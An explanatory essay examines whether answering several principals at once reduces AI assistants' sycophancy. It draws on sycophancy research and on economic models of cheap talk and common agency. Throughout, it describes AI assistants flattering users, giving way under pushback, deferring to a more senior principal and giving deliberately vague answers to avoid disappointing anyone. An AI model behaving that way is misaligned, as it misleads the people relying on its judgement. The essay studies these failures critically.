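# Does serving several principals at once reduce an AI assistant's sycophancy?

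## Sycophancy, principals and the claim to be tested

Sycophancy in an AI assistant is the tendency to shift an answer towards what a person wants to hear. Suppose two co-authors, Ruth and Daniel, have each drafted an opening for the same article. In separate conversations, each asks an assistant whether their own draft is the better one, and it says yes both times. They then ask again in a shared conversation, where both write to the assistant and see every reply, so it can no longer tell each of them that they have won. It may give the verdict it would have given without knowing who wrote which draft. Or it may praise both drafts lavishly, side with whichever co-author seems more senior, or say something too vague to disappoint anyone.

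### What counts as sycophancy

A reply is sycophantic when the model departs from its independent answer to agree with the person asking. The independent answer is the one it gives when the prompt doesn't reveal who holds which view. A researcher could get it by pasting in both drafts without names and asking which is better. If the model picks Ruth's, then its agreement with Daniel was sycophantic and its agreement with Ruth was not, though the two replies may read much alike. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) applies a strict version of this baseline to factual questions. It counts agreement as sycophantic when the model repeats a false claim, and it includes only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that ignorance is not mistaken for sycophancy. Matters of taste have no correct answer to check against, so the independent answer is the only baseline.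 That answer may reflect poor judgement, and it may vary between runs. If a model prefers Ruth's draft in six runs out of ten, a researcher can only look for a change in that rate.

The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim that the user has stated or implied. Another is changing an answer after the user objects to it. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) calls such a change progressive if it leads to a correct answer and regressive if it leads to a wrong one. Social sycophancy protects a person's self-image, and it can occur where no fact is in dispute. If Ruth complains about working with Daniel, the assistant may tell her that her anger is justified (validation), avoid advising her to drop her draft (indirectness), or accept her premise that Daniel is the problem (accepted framing).

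Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. Almost all the experts called sycophancy a significant problem, but their individual ratings matched poorly, with a reliability of 0.18 (1 is perfect agreement). They recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic but were divided over softened feedback and a deferential tone. The choice of measure can also reverse a result. Ye and colleagues point out that *SycEval* ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while a benchmark of social sycophancy ranked Gemini as the least sycophantic.

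*FIGS* (2026) objects that *SycEval* (Fanous and colleagues) labels any change of answer as sycophancy and so mixes justified updates with capitulation. The objection has merit, because about three quarters of the changes *SycEval* counted ended at the correct answer. Its regressive rate, which covers only changes to an incorrect answer, is the safer figure to use.

In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five different ways of measuring sycophancy. None of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive it, although the word describes an attempt to win somebody's favour. In a later study reported by Stanford University (2026), participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic assistants as objective at the same rate. Perception is therefore a poor substitute for the independent answer, because the person being flattered may not notice.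 Daniel might notice at once that a reply flatters Ruth, which is one reason to think a second reader could matter.

### How training can produce it

Developers usually train an assistant in stages. The model learns to predict text in pre-training, to imitate example answers to instructions in supervised fine-tuning, and to produce answers people prefer in preference alignment, which uses judgements about which of two answers is better. The familiar explanation of sycophancy concerns this last stage and goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which found that matching a user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted human preference. It also found that people preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

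Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known kind of preference alignment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the explanation formally in three steps.

1. People compare pairs of answers. On a prompt that contains a mistaken belief, some of them favour the answer that endorses it, perhaps because it feels more supportive or because they share the mistake.
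2. A second model, the reward model, learns a score r for each answer, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. If the comparisons tilt towards agreement, so do the scores. The tilt depends on the strength of preferences as well as their number: a few agreeing answers that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh many that win narrowly.
3. Training moves the assistant towards high-scoring answers while limiting how far it drifts from its starting point. In the idealised case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where β is the strength of the optimisation.

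The third step makes whichever kind of answer scores higher more frequent. Suppose the model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time and β is 1. If agreeing answers score one unit higher than correcting ones, agreement rises to about 54%. If they score one unit lower, it falls to about 14%. When agreeing answers score one unit higher but the model starts at only 1% agreement, the rate rises to just under 3%, so the step has little effect on a model that already corrects the belief almost every time.

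Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor agreement. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each test prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

Human judgements may favour validation less than the familiar explanation assumes. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large preference datasets. The chosen answer was more often the more validating of the two, but by margins of only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, which were often largest where agreement was appropriate. Grading rubrics written by a language model can also encourage sycophancy. The same researchers had a model write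 rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and the social-harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. Training a small model on rubrics that stressed such values produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than training on rubrics that stressed their opposites. The researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is.

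A more direct challenge came in November 2026 from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). It tested three open models, using copies their developers had released from each stage of training, for giving way under pushback, agreement with the user's opinions and social sycophancy. In all nine comparisons, the model already had at least 92% of its later sycophancy score before preference alignment began. Preference alignment raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 points on average. Social sycophancy rose during supervised fine-tuning, by 27 to 35 points over the pre-trained model. Giving way under pushback was highest in the pre-trained models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. One model's largest late increase in opinion agreement came from a stage that rewards answers a program can check and does not use human approval.

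This result is compatible with the three-step mechanism but undermines the claim that it is the main cause of sycophancy, at least for these models. The mathematics predicts a rise only where scores favour agreement, so a rise in four cases out of nine does not contradict it. But a model can evidently become sycophantic by imitating agreeable text, without anyone rewarding it for pleasing people. In a survey by Ye and colleagues earlier in the year, 88.7% of experts named preference learning as the primary cause. They may still be partly right, because the three models are small and other language models, themselves trained on human preferences, wrote a good share of the fine-tuning examples. Yang and colleagues say they cannot rule out that human approval influenced the models through those examples.

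### Principals, rewards and cues

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions and interests the assistant should serve. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, names three kinds: Anthropic, operators and users. An operator is a business that builds a product on the model and sets its instructions, usually without following conversations as they happen. Users are the people who talk to the product. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly distinguishes OpenAI, developers and users, with a "chain of command" to settle which instruction applies when instructions conflict. A counterparty is someone the assistant talks to but does not serve, such as the other side in a negotiation. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards counterparties without representing their interests.

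By these definitions, almost every commercial assistant already has several principals, yet sycophancy persists, so having more principals cannot be the remedy by itself. The developer and the operator seldom care which draft is better, and they aren't looking for praise. Any reduction in sycophancy would depend on whether the principals want different answers to the same question, as Ruth and Daniel do.

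The claim that a second principal weakens an assistant's incentive to flatter the first can mean two different things. It would be clear enough for a human adviser, who hopes for a fee, a promotion or goodwill. A deployed model receives no payment for its replies and gains nothing from a user's approval, although users' ratings may feed into a later round of training.

Serving several principals can mean different rewards during training. A developer could have people with opposing wishes judge the same reply, so that flattering one of them no longer earned a high score. Shapira and colleagues make a related conjecture, which they did not test, that a reward model should favour agreement more when the people who wrote the prompts also judge the answers than when separate people do.

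The claim can also mean that different cues in the conversation determine whether an unchanged model falls into a trained habit. The bias that Shapira and colleagues describe favours whichever stance the prompt signals, so the same model can lean both ways on one topic, depending on who is asking. The best evidence that cues matter on their own comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who did no retraining in this part of their work. They placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question designed to elicit agreement with that user. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of some other person made little difference. The user's profile added only 3.87 points when a long run of unrelated technical text separated it from the question.

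The profiles were synthetic and described one person at a time, so the experiment does not show what happens when an assistant has two people's wishes to consider. It does suggest that position matters. In a shared conversation, the wish stated closest to the question may influence the answer most, so Daniel might have more influence if he wrote last.

The two meanings require different evidence. If the effect depends on rewards, putting Ruth and Daniel in one conversation with an existing model may not change anything, because its training is over. If it depends on cues, existing models should already show it, though perhaps erratically, since most of their training will have involved one user at a time.

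### The claim

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) give the closest published statement of the idea in *Alignment Without Understanding*. They observe that human flattery often takes place in front of others, who may endorse or ridicule it. AI sycophancy usually happens in a one-to-one conversation and works as a "private mirror", with no audience to correct it. They offer this as a conceptual contrast and do not test how an audience would affect sycophancy.

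The strongest form of the claim is that when two principals want opposite answers, honesty becomes the assistant's safest course, even if its character is no better. Departing from the independent answer to please one principal displeases the other. Praising Ruth's draft, for example, pleases her but displeases Daniel. If the two count equally, the gain and loss in approval cancel, and even a slight preference for accuracy is enough to settle the reply. The 2023 analysis of human preferences gives some ground for expecting such a preference, since it found that people reward truthfulness as well as agreement. The honest answer is also the easiest to defend to whoever is disappointed. The argument assumes that the wishes really are opposed, that both people see the reply, and that neither carries more weight.

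The claim fails most simply if the assistant flatters everyone. It can call both Ruth's and Daniel's drafts "beautifully written" without contradiction, even though only one can be the better draft. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* treats agreement and praise as separate behaviours, so a second principal might curb one and leave the other unchanged, or even encourage it. Much social sycophancy can also be directed at both people without contradiction, as when an assistant tells two quarrelling people that each is right to feel hurt.

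The pressures to please each principal also stop cancelling out when they are unequal. If a third co-author sides with Ruth, the assistant may follow the two-to-one majority. It may also follow whoever has more power. Developers intend some of this deference. Anthropic, for example, tells Claude to lean towards the operator's instructions in a genuine conflict with a user, within limits that protect the user. Deferring to a principal about what task to do is part of serving them, but it is sycophancy to let the same deference decide which draft is better.

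The last possibility is equivocation, an answer so vague that it contradicts nobody. Anthropic calls giving deliberately vague answers to placate people "epistemic cowardice" and counts it as a breach of honesty. A study that only measures whether the assistant took Ruth's side would record equivocation as an improvement. Detecting it again requires a comparison with the model's independent answer. If the model finds the two drafts equally good when it sees no names, then "both have their merits" is a fair report. If it picks Ruth's nine times in ten without names, but says both have merits once both authors are reading, then adding the second reader has replaced flattery with evasion.

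## One adviser speaking to two listeners: the Farrell and Gibbons model

Economists worked out how a second listener affects an adviser's honesty long before AI assistants existed. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows something that two listeners want to know. The speaker's statements are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker faces no direct penalty for making them and nobody can verify them. The model gives exact conditions under which a second listener's presence makes an adviser honest with the first, and under which it makes an honest adviser dishonest.

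### When a listener can believe the adviser

The model has two possible states of the world. In the co-authors' case, Ruth's draft is better in state 1 and Daniel's is better in state 2. Only the adviser knows the state. Ruth and Daniel share an estimate, π, of the probability of state 1. After hearing the adviser, each author chooses either action 1, which treats Ruth's draft as better, or action 2, which treats Daniel's as better. Each author gains from an action that matches the state and gets nothing from a mismatch, so both are better off knowing the truth, whatever they hope to hear. Neither author's gain depends on what the other does.

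The adviser's payoff is the sum of what it receives from Ruth's action and from Daniel's. If Ruth's action matches the state, the adviser receives v₁ in state 1 or v₂ in state 2. The corresponding payoffs from Daniel are w₁ and w₂. The adviser receives zero from a listener whose action doesn't match the state, so a negative payoff means that the adviser would rather that listener got it wrong in that state. With v = (3, −1), the adviser gains 3 if Ruth correctly concludes that her draft is better and loses 1 if she correctly concludes that it is worse.

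Suppose Ruth is alone with the adviser and believes what she hears. Telling the truth earns the adviser v₁ in state 1 and v₂ in state 2, while a lie earns zero in either state. The adviser is therefore honest in private only if v₁ and v₂ are both positive. With v = (3, −1), the adviser would tell Ruth in either state that her draft is better, as a flatterer does. Ruth knows the adviser's payoffs, so she foresees this, ignores the advice and acts on her prior estimate. Economists call this outcome pooling, because the adviser says the same thing in every state.

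In public, both authors hear the same statement. The adviser now earns v₁ + w₁ for telling the truth in state 1, v₂ + w₂ for telling it in state 2, and zero for a lie that both believe. The adviser can be honest in public only if neither sum is negative. (At exactly zero the adviser is indifferent, and the model allows the truth.) An adviser who would be honest with each author alone will therefore also be honest with both together, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is non-negative, though one who is honest with both together may not be honest with each alone.

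### The five cases

Farrell and Gibbons sort the possibilities into five cases. The payoffs in this table are illustrative. Ruth is the first listener, and Daniel, or whoever takes his place, is the second.

| Case | v | w | v + w | Honest with first alone? | Honest with second alone? | Honest in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
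| No communication | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (6, −2) | No | No | No |
| Mutual discipline | (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | (2, 2) | No | No | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | (4, 4) | (−3, 2) | (1, 6) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Subversion | (1, 1) | (−3, 2) | (−2, 3) | Yes | No | No |

In the hopeful case, called mutual discipline, the adviser would flatter either author in private, but in public the truth earns it 2 in both states and a lie earns nothing. Farrell and Gibbons compare this to a firm that wants bond-raters to think it profitable and its union to think it poor. Neither audience could trust what the firm told it alone, but a public statement may be credible because a lie that helps the firm with one audience hurts it with the other.

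The second listener adds no discipline if they want the same flattering answer as the first. Suppose Ruth brings a friend who also hopes her draft will win, so that v = w = (3, −1). The adviser's loss from telling the truth in state 2 doubles, from 1 to 2.

In the last two rows, Daniel's payoffs are identical, and the adviser loses 3 if Daniel learns that Ruth's draft is better. When the adviser gains 4 from being honest with Ruth, that outweighs the loss, and Daniel gets honest advice too. When the adviser gains only 1, the adviser announces that Daniel's draft is better whichever draft is better, and Ruth doesn't get the honest verdict she would have gotten in private. Similarly, someone writing a reference letter may be less candid if the candidate will read it.

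The mutual-discipline numbers can be split into f, the value to the adviser of each author's approval, and a, the value to the adviser of each author being right. Ruth's payoffs are then f + a in state 1 and a − f in state 2, so f = 2 and a = 1 give (3, −1). In private, the adviser is honest only if accuracy is worth at least as much as approval. In public, the two approvals cancel, and honesty earns the adviser 2a in either state.

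This result is weaker when the adviser values one author's approval more than the other's, because public honesty then requires the difference between the two values to be no more than 2a. If Daniel is head of the department and his approval is worth 5 while Ruth's is still worth 2, the difference of 3 is too large, and the adviser sides with Daniel whatever the truth is. Adding listeners to one side weakens honesty less, because each new listener also adds to the value of accuracy. If a third co-author shares Ruth's hopes and her payoffs, the sums are (5, 1) and the adviser stays honest. Honesty would fail only if Ruth's side had at least four people against Daniel alone.

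### Why the adviser may prefer to be vague

Pooling is always possible in this model, even when honesty is also possible. If the listeners expect to learn nothing, the adviser can't inform them through the usual words and loses nothing by being vague. Farrell and Gibbons therefore ask which outcome the adviser would prefer. Their example is a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. Each employee would leave if she knew the other had won, but stays while she thinks she has a fair chance. The boss wants to keep both, so he does best by remaining "inscrutable".

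The same can happen with Ruth and Daniel. Suppose that each draft is equally likely to be the better one, and that each author gains 2 from backing their own draft when it is better but only 1 from backing the other's when that is better. With no advice, Ruth backs her own draft when π is above one third, and Daniel backs his when π is below two thirds, so at one half each backs their own. If v = (3, −1) and w = (−1, 3), a vague reply earns the adviser 3 in state 1, where Ruth is right and Daniel's mistake adds 0, and 3 in state 2, where Daniel is right and Ruth's mistake adds 0. An honest reply earns only 2 in either state.

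If approval is worth f to the adviser and accuracy is worth a, a vague answer is worth f + a and an honest one 2a, so the adviser does better by being vague whenever f is greater than a. Under the same condition, the adviser would have flattered each author in private. The advisers who most need a second listener therefore have the most reason to equivocate in front of both. They could do this by saying "Both have their merits" or by praising both drafts lavishly.

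Vagueness loses its appeal when it leaves one listener with an unwelcome belief. If π is 0.8, both authors assume that Ruth's draft is better unless they hear otherwise. A vague reply then earns 2 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, while honesty earns 2 in both. In state 2 the adviser would want to name Daniel's draft, and could do so credibly by pointing out that there would be no reason to name it if it were not the better one. Farrell and Gibbons argue that such a speech would end pooling. The inscrutable boss does not want to make one. The model therefore predicts the most equivocation when each person already leans toward their own view, and the least when both lean the same way.

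### The laboratory test

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, ran the first laboratory test of the model, with 48 students at Princeton. In each round, a speaker saw the result of a coin toss and sent the message "Heads" or "Tails", which could be false. The listener then chose between two actions, and speaker and listener both earned points worth money. Participants played 18 rounds in pairs, then 20 in groups of three, where two listeners received the same message. Each three-person game combined two of the earlier pair games, so the economists could see the effect of adding a second listener. The computer reassigned groups and roles every round, so participants had little chance to build reputations.

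The table gives the percentage of messages that were true. A speaker whose messages carried no information would be right half the time.

| Case | First listener alone | Second listener alone | Both listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97.2 | 95.8 | 100 |
| One-sided discipline | 95.8 | 72.2 | 92.2 |
| Mutual discipline | 43.1 | 62.5 | 93.8 |
| Subversion | 97.2 | 72.2 | 79.7 |
| No communication | 72.2 | 62.5 | 56.3 |

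The mutual-discipline games most resemble flattery, because the speaker wanted each listener to take the same action whichever way the coin fell. In these games, the second listener had almost the full predicted effect. Subversion was much weaker than predicted, with truth-telling falling from 97.2% to 79.7% instead of the predicted 50%. Many speakers evidently disliked lying even when it benefited them.

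Speakers behaved as predicted in all ten comparisons between a three-person game and one of its component games. This record is a little less impressive because six of the predictions were for no change, and one of those six comparisons showed a 16-point drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The four predicted changes were all clear. The three-person rounds always came second, but practice alone cannot explain these changes, because truth-telling rose in three of the comparisons and fell in the fourth.

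Listeners changed as predicted in eight comparisons, with two exceptions. In the mutual-discipline game, trust rose by too little to be statistically significant. The more troubling exception was in the one-sided discipline game, where the listener whose interests conflicted with the speaker's acted on the message only 17.2% of the time, although 92.2% of messages were true. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these listeners considered their own conflict with the speaker but overlooked the other listener. That can't be the whole explanation, because people in the same position with no second listener acted on the message 55.6% of the time. Adding a second listener can evidently make a speaker honest without leading listeners to believe the speaker. Such errors became rarer over the 20 rounds. Battaglini and Makarov add in the journal version, *Cheap talk with multiple audiences* (2014),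 that some participants were systematically truthful as speakers and trusting as listeners.

The experiment provides little evidence about equivocation. Speakers had only two messages, neither of them vague, and listeners who learned nothing had no reason, given their payoffs, to favour either action. Speakers therefore lacked the attraction of leaving both listeners content.

In a second laboratory study, *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (2013), Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues also found that speaking in public disciplined speakers, but much less than the theory predicts. Neither study covers listeners whose choices affect each other, as Ruth's and Daniel's would if they had to agree on one opening. Li and Peeters tested such a case in *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, where an established firm had reason to understate demand to two possible competitors.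 Speakers were more truthful than predicted and listeners picked up the information, but the competitors' decisions about entering the market were no more efficient than without communication.

### What later theory changes

With only two states, a speaker reveals either everything or nothing. In the master's thesis *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) allows three states (three "types" of speaker) and finds a case that the 1989 model rules out, called mutual subversion. Each listener would learn something if the speaker addressed them privately, but neither learns anything when the speaker addresses both publicly.

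McLean's example is a fundraiser with two possible sponsors. The project may be the first sponsor's favourite, the second's favourite or a compromise that both accept, and each sponsor would try to obstruct the other's favourite. In private, the fundraiser can tell a sponsor if the project is that sponsor's favourite and otherwise keep to generalities. In public, announcing that the project is one sponsor's favourite would provoke the other, so the fundraiser says nothing useful about any project. This result depends on what the sponsors would guess if they heard only that the project was not the compromise. If each would assume that it was their own favourite, the fundraiser could at least reveal a compromise truthfully.

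Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, model questions whose answers lie on a scale, such as how much of a draft needs rewriting. The truth can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a listener's bias is the distance between the action the listener would choose and the action the speaker would like. If the speaker cares equally about both listeners, speaking to them publicly works like speaking to a single listener whose bias is the average of theirs. In the paper's main example, no information gets through once that average reaches a quarter of the scale.

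- If the biases are +½ and −½, neither listener can learn anything in private. The average is zero, so both can learn the exact truth in public.
- If the biases are 0 and ½, the first listener can learn everything in private. The average is ¼, so neither learns anything in public.

A second listener therefore helps most when the two listeners disagree sharply with each other and their disagreements with the speaker roughly balance. Goltsman and Pavlov also state that mutual subversion cannot arise in their model. Their result probably differs from McLean's because the payoffs differ. McLean's speaker gets zero from any mistaken action, however small the mistake, while the payoff to Goltsman and Pavlov's speaker depends on how large each listener's mistake is.

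Combining public and private messages can also leave the speaker with a smaller loss than using either alone. With biases of 0 and ¼, the speaker can tell both listeners whether the true value is above or below about 0.73, then privately give the first listener the exact figure if it is above. The speaker's average loss is 0.129, compared with 0.135 for the best purely public arrangement and 0.146 for the best private one. The announcement stops the speaker from telling the two listeners incompatible things, and the private message adds detail that the second listener would not have believed.

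### How well assistants and users fit the model

The speaker in these models calculates which message will serve its own interest best, but a language model with a stated interest in misleading someone may not, at least in the way the theory describes. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a number between 0 and 1 and told them that they would do best if a listener's guess was too high by a small amount, called the bias. In theory, a calculating speaker with the largest bias tested, 0.12, could credibly tell a calculating listener only whether the number was above or below 0.26. The language models usually announced the true number plus the bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it to recover the number. On a measure where 1 is full disclosure and 0 is none, their messages scored 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, against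 a theoretical maximum of 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

Some of the models could produce the strategic answer with help. When the researchers supplied the number of ranges that the theory allows, the four reasoning models named a correct range in 20 to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. None adopted the strategy unprompted, but it would have earned them less in this test because the simulated listener had already learned to correct for their exaggeration. Hasani Balyani and colleagues so leave open what the models would do when vagueness benefits them, which is the situation that matters for equivocation. They also tested only one listener at a time.

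An assistant that ignores payoffs in its prompt could still learn the behaviour in training. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents learned a one-listener game by reinforcement, and the agents' messages tended to become less informative as their bias grew. If Ruth's and Daniel's reactions to the same reply supplied the reward, training might favour the reply with the highest combined reward. In the worked example above, that is the vague reply, which earns 3, while the honest one earns 2.

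The model also assumes that listeners discount biased advice. Even the Princeton students, who could see the payoffs, often didn't. In the two flattery-like games with a single listener, they acted on the message 80.6% and 84.7% of the time, although only 43.1% and 62.5% of messages were true. Users of AI assistants may be more trusting. In a live experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a real past conflict with an AI model, and they trusted the sycophantic version more.

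Knowing about the bias doesn't reliably solve this problem. Many of the users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) thought ChatGPT's sycophancy was a deliberate business decision to keep them engaged. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy became sceptical while others accepted or even welcomed it. In the paper's simulations, perfectly rational users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic became certain of a falsehood less often than users who did not know. But when between 10 and 50% of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, the informed users still became certain of a falsehood more often than they did with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, they detected the sycophancy more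 easily.

Trusting listeners don't change the conditions for honesty, because those conditions were derived by asking what the adviser would say to someone who believes it. Trust does change the harm, because a trusting Ruth acts on flattery that would be useless and mislead nobody in the 1989 model. With trusting listeners, private flattery also benefits the adviser. If it tells each author separately that their own draft is better, it gets a payoff of 3 in either state, the same as for a vague reply to both. Bringing such authors into one conversation spares them the false verdicts, but as long as the adviser can be vague, they may still not learn which draft is better.

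## One agent rewarded by several principals: common agency

In the cheap-talk model, the adviser's payoffs are fixed before anyone speaks. But the people an adviser serves often also decide how to reward it. When several principals separately reward one agent, economists call the arrangement common agency. Mastrolia and Ren (2018), in *Principal-Agent Problem with Common Agency without Communication*, give the example of a beekeeper working for several crop-owners who share a field, each of whom wants the bees on her own crop. *Common Agency and Coordination* (1997) points out that legislators are in a similar position because they answer to voters, contributors and party officials at once. Work on common agency offers the closest theoretical support for the claim that a second principal reduces flattery, because principals with conflicting aims can leave an agent with little reason to please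 any of them.

### What the principals offer and what the agent chooses

The standard model comes from Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*. Suppose that Ruth and Daniel hire a human editor for their article.

1. Each author, without consulting the other, announces what they will pay for every possible outcome.
2. The editor sees both offers, decides whether to take the job, and chooses how to do it. The authors cannot observe this choice.
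3. The editor's work makes some outcomes more likely than others. Everyone sees the outcome, and the authors pay.

The editor cares about the total payment, not who pays which part. Ruth can therefore cancel Daniel's offer and set a different total, and he can do the same to her. The offers are in equilibrium only when neither author wants to change the total. Bernheim and Whinston prove that this total is always the cheapest way to get the editor to do what he does in equilibrium. If the authors lose by not coordinating, it is because the editor does something other than what they would have chosen together.

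The editor may, for example, put in too little effort. Suppose more careful editing would be worth 10 to each author but would add 12 to the editor's pay, partly because he wants compensation for the risk of pay that depends on luck. One person acting for both authors would pay for the extra care, since their joint gain of 20 is more than 12. In the equilibrium without coordination, neither author does, because each compares a gain of 10 with the full extra cost of 12.

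This loss disappears if the editor doesn't mind risk, has no preference between ways of working, or already prefers what the authors jointly want. It also disappears if the authors pay an intermediary who alone deals with the editor. Bernheim and Whinston stress that the authors must be unable to pay the editor directly, because side payments would bring back the original problem.

### Opposed principals and weak incentives

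When the principals' interests are exactly opposed, the same model gives a more hopeful result. Suppose the editor must choose between the two openings, and each author values having their own chosen at 10, so their gains total 10 either way. In the equilibrium that Bernheim and Whinston construct, Ruth offers 10 more for her opening than for Daniel's, and Daniel offers 10 more for his than for Ruth's. The editor receives the same total whichever he chooses, so he does what he would have done for a flat fee.

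That is good news only if an editor on a flat fee would choose the better opening. The two offers cancel each other out but add no incentive to choose well, so a lazy editor stays lazy and one who likes purple prose still favours it. The result also requires the authors to have equal stakes. If having his opening chosen is worth 15 to Daniel, the authors' joint gain is larger when he wins, and the total reward can favour him.

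Avinash Dixit's better-known argument concerns principals who want different things from the same agent, not opposite answers to one question. It helps explain why public bodies with many masters often have weak incentives. He made it in the 1990s, in *The Making of Economic Policy* and *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (1997). *Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of notes for Dixit's Princeton course *Economics of Uncertainty*, works through the algebra.

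Suppose the editor now has two tasks, improving Ruth's half of the article and improving Daniel's. Each author pays a fixed fee plus a bonus for each unit of improvement in either half, and a bonus can be negative. Let p be the value to Ruth of one unit of improvement in her half, α the editor's dislike of risk, v the amount of luck in the result, and k how quickly effort becomes burdensome. If the authors set the bonuses together, the editor receives p/(1 + αvk) per unit for Ruth's half. If they act separately, the bonus has two parts:

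- Ruth offers p(1 + αvk)/(1 + 2αvk), which is more than the joint bonus.
- Daniel sets a penalty of pαvk/(1 + 2αvk) on improvements to Ruth's half.

The two bonuses add up to p/(1 + 2αvk), and with n principals the total is p/(1 + nαvk). If p and αvk are both 1, Ruth and Daniel would jointly set a bonus of 0.5. Acting separately, Ruth pays 0.67 and Daniel takes back 0.33, which leaves 0.33. With five principals, the total is 0.17.

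Daniel imposes the penalty to save money, not out of spite. Ruth's bonus makes the editor work harder and exposes him to risk. The penalty reduces both the extra work and the risk, so the editor accepts a lower fixed fee, and Daniel keeps the difference. If Daniel could not see how Ruth's half turned out, or a rule stopped him from basing pay on it, the bonus would return to full strength.

This argument supports the claim less than it first appears to. Weak incentives reduce an agent's effort on useful work as well as on flattery, so a careless assistant would fit the theory as well as an honest one. More principals also weaken the incentives only if the agent dislikes risk. If α is zero, the bonus is p however many principals there are. Reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward, so the trained model is more like an agent with α at zero. The simpler arithmetic of the two openings,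 where opposite rewards for the same answer sum to zero, does carry over to training.

Having several principals can also strengthen an agent's incentives. In Carrasco (2010), *Common Agency, Organizational Design and the Hold-Up Problem*, a firm carries out two public projects and knows better than its regulators how cheaply it can do so. A single regulator tolerates some excess cost on both projects, because demanding less effort reduces the profit the firm can make from its private knowledge. When each project has its own regulator, leniency reduces that profit less, because the firm puts some of the effort it saves on one project into the other. Each regulator is therefore stricter than a single one would be, and the firm has stronger incentives to cut costs.

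Carrasco also reports a result by Costa, Ferreira and Moreira (2005) that is closer to the co-authors' case. Their model is like Dixit's, but each principal is biased towards some activities. If the biases are large enough, two principals can do better than one, because competition between them offsets their biases. As in the cheap-talk model, the second principal helps most when the first would have done the most harm alone.

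### A small model of an answer pulled two ways

Many questions have answers that lie on a scale. A small model, made up here for illustration and not taken from any published work, shows what opposed wishes do to such an answer. Suppose the assistant rates the two drafts from −10 (Daniel's is far better) to 10 (Ruth's is far better), with 0 for a tie. Let t be the true rating and uᵢ the rating that user i wants to hear. The assistant chooses the answer x that minimises

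L(x − t)² + Σ wᵢ(x − uᵢ)²

where L is the weight it puts on the truth and wᵢ the weight it puts on pleasing user i. Setting the derivative to zero gives the error:

x − t = Σ wᵢ(uᵢ − t) / (L + Σ wᵢ)

All the weights in this table are 1 except in the last row, where Daniel's is 3.

| Truth | What the users want | Answer | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ruth 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | Ruth 10, a friend 10 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
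| 0 | Ruth 10, Daniel −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Ruth 10, Daniel −10 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 0 | Ruth 10, Daniel −10 (weight 3) | −4 | 4 |

The third row is the best case for the claim, but the two opposite pulls cancel there only because the truth lies exactly halfway between the two wishes. In the fourth row, Ruth's draft really is far better, and the correct rating is 10. Alone with the assistant, Ruth would have heard 10 and Daniel would have heard 0. In a shared conversation, Daniel's presence moves the rating Ruth hears 6.67 points away from the truth. Both hear 3.33, so he is better informed than he would have been alone and she is worse informed.

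A shared conversation still does better over most of the scale. With wishes at 10 and −10, the two private answers are wrong by 5 points on average, wherever the truth lies between them. The shared answer is wrong by two thirds of the truth's distance from the midpoint, so it is more accurate than the private answers are on average unless the truth is more than 7.5 points from the midpoint, where one author is almost entirely right.

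One important assumption here is that L stays the same when more people join. If each user also rewards accuracy, as in the cheap-talk model's split between approval and accuracy, L grows with the number of users. The error with Ruth and her friend would then be 5, no worse than with Ruth alone.

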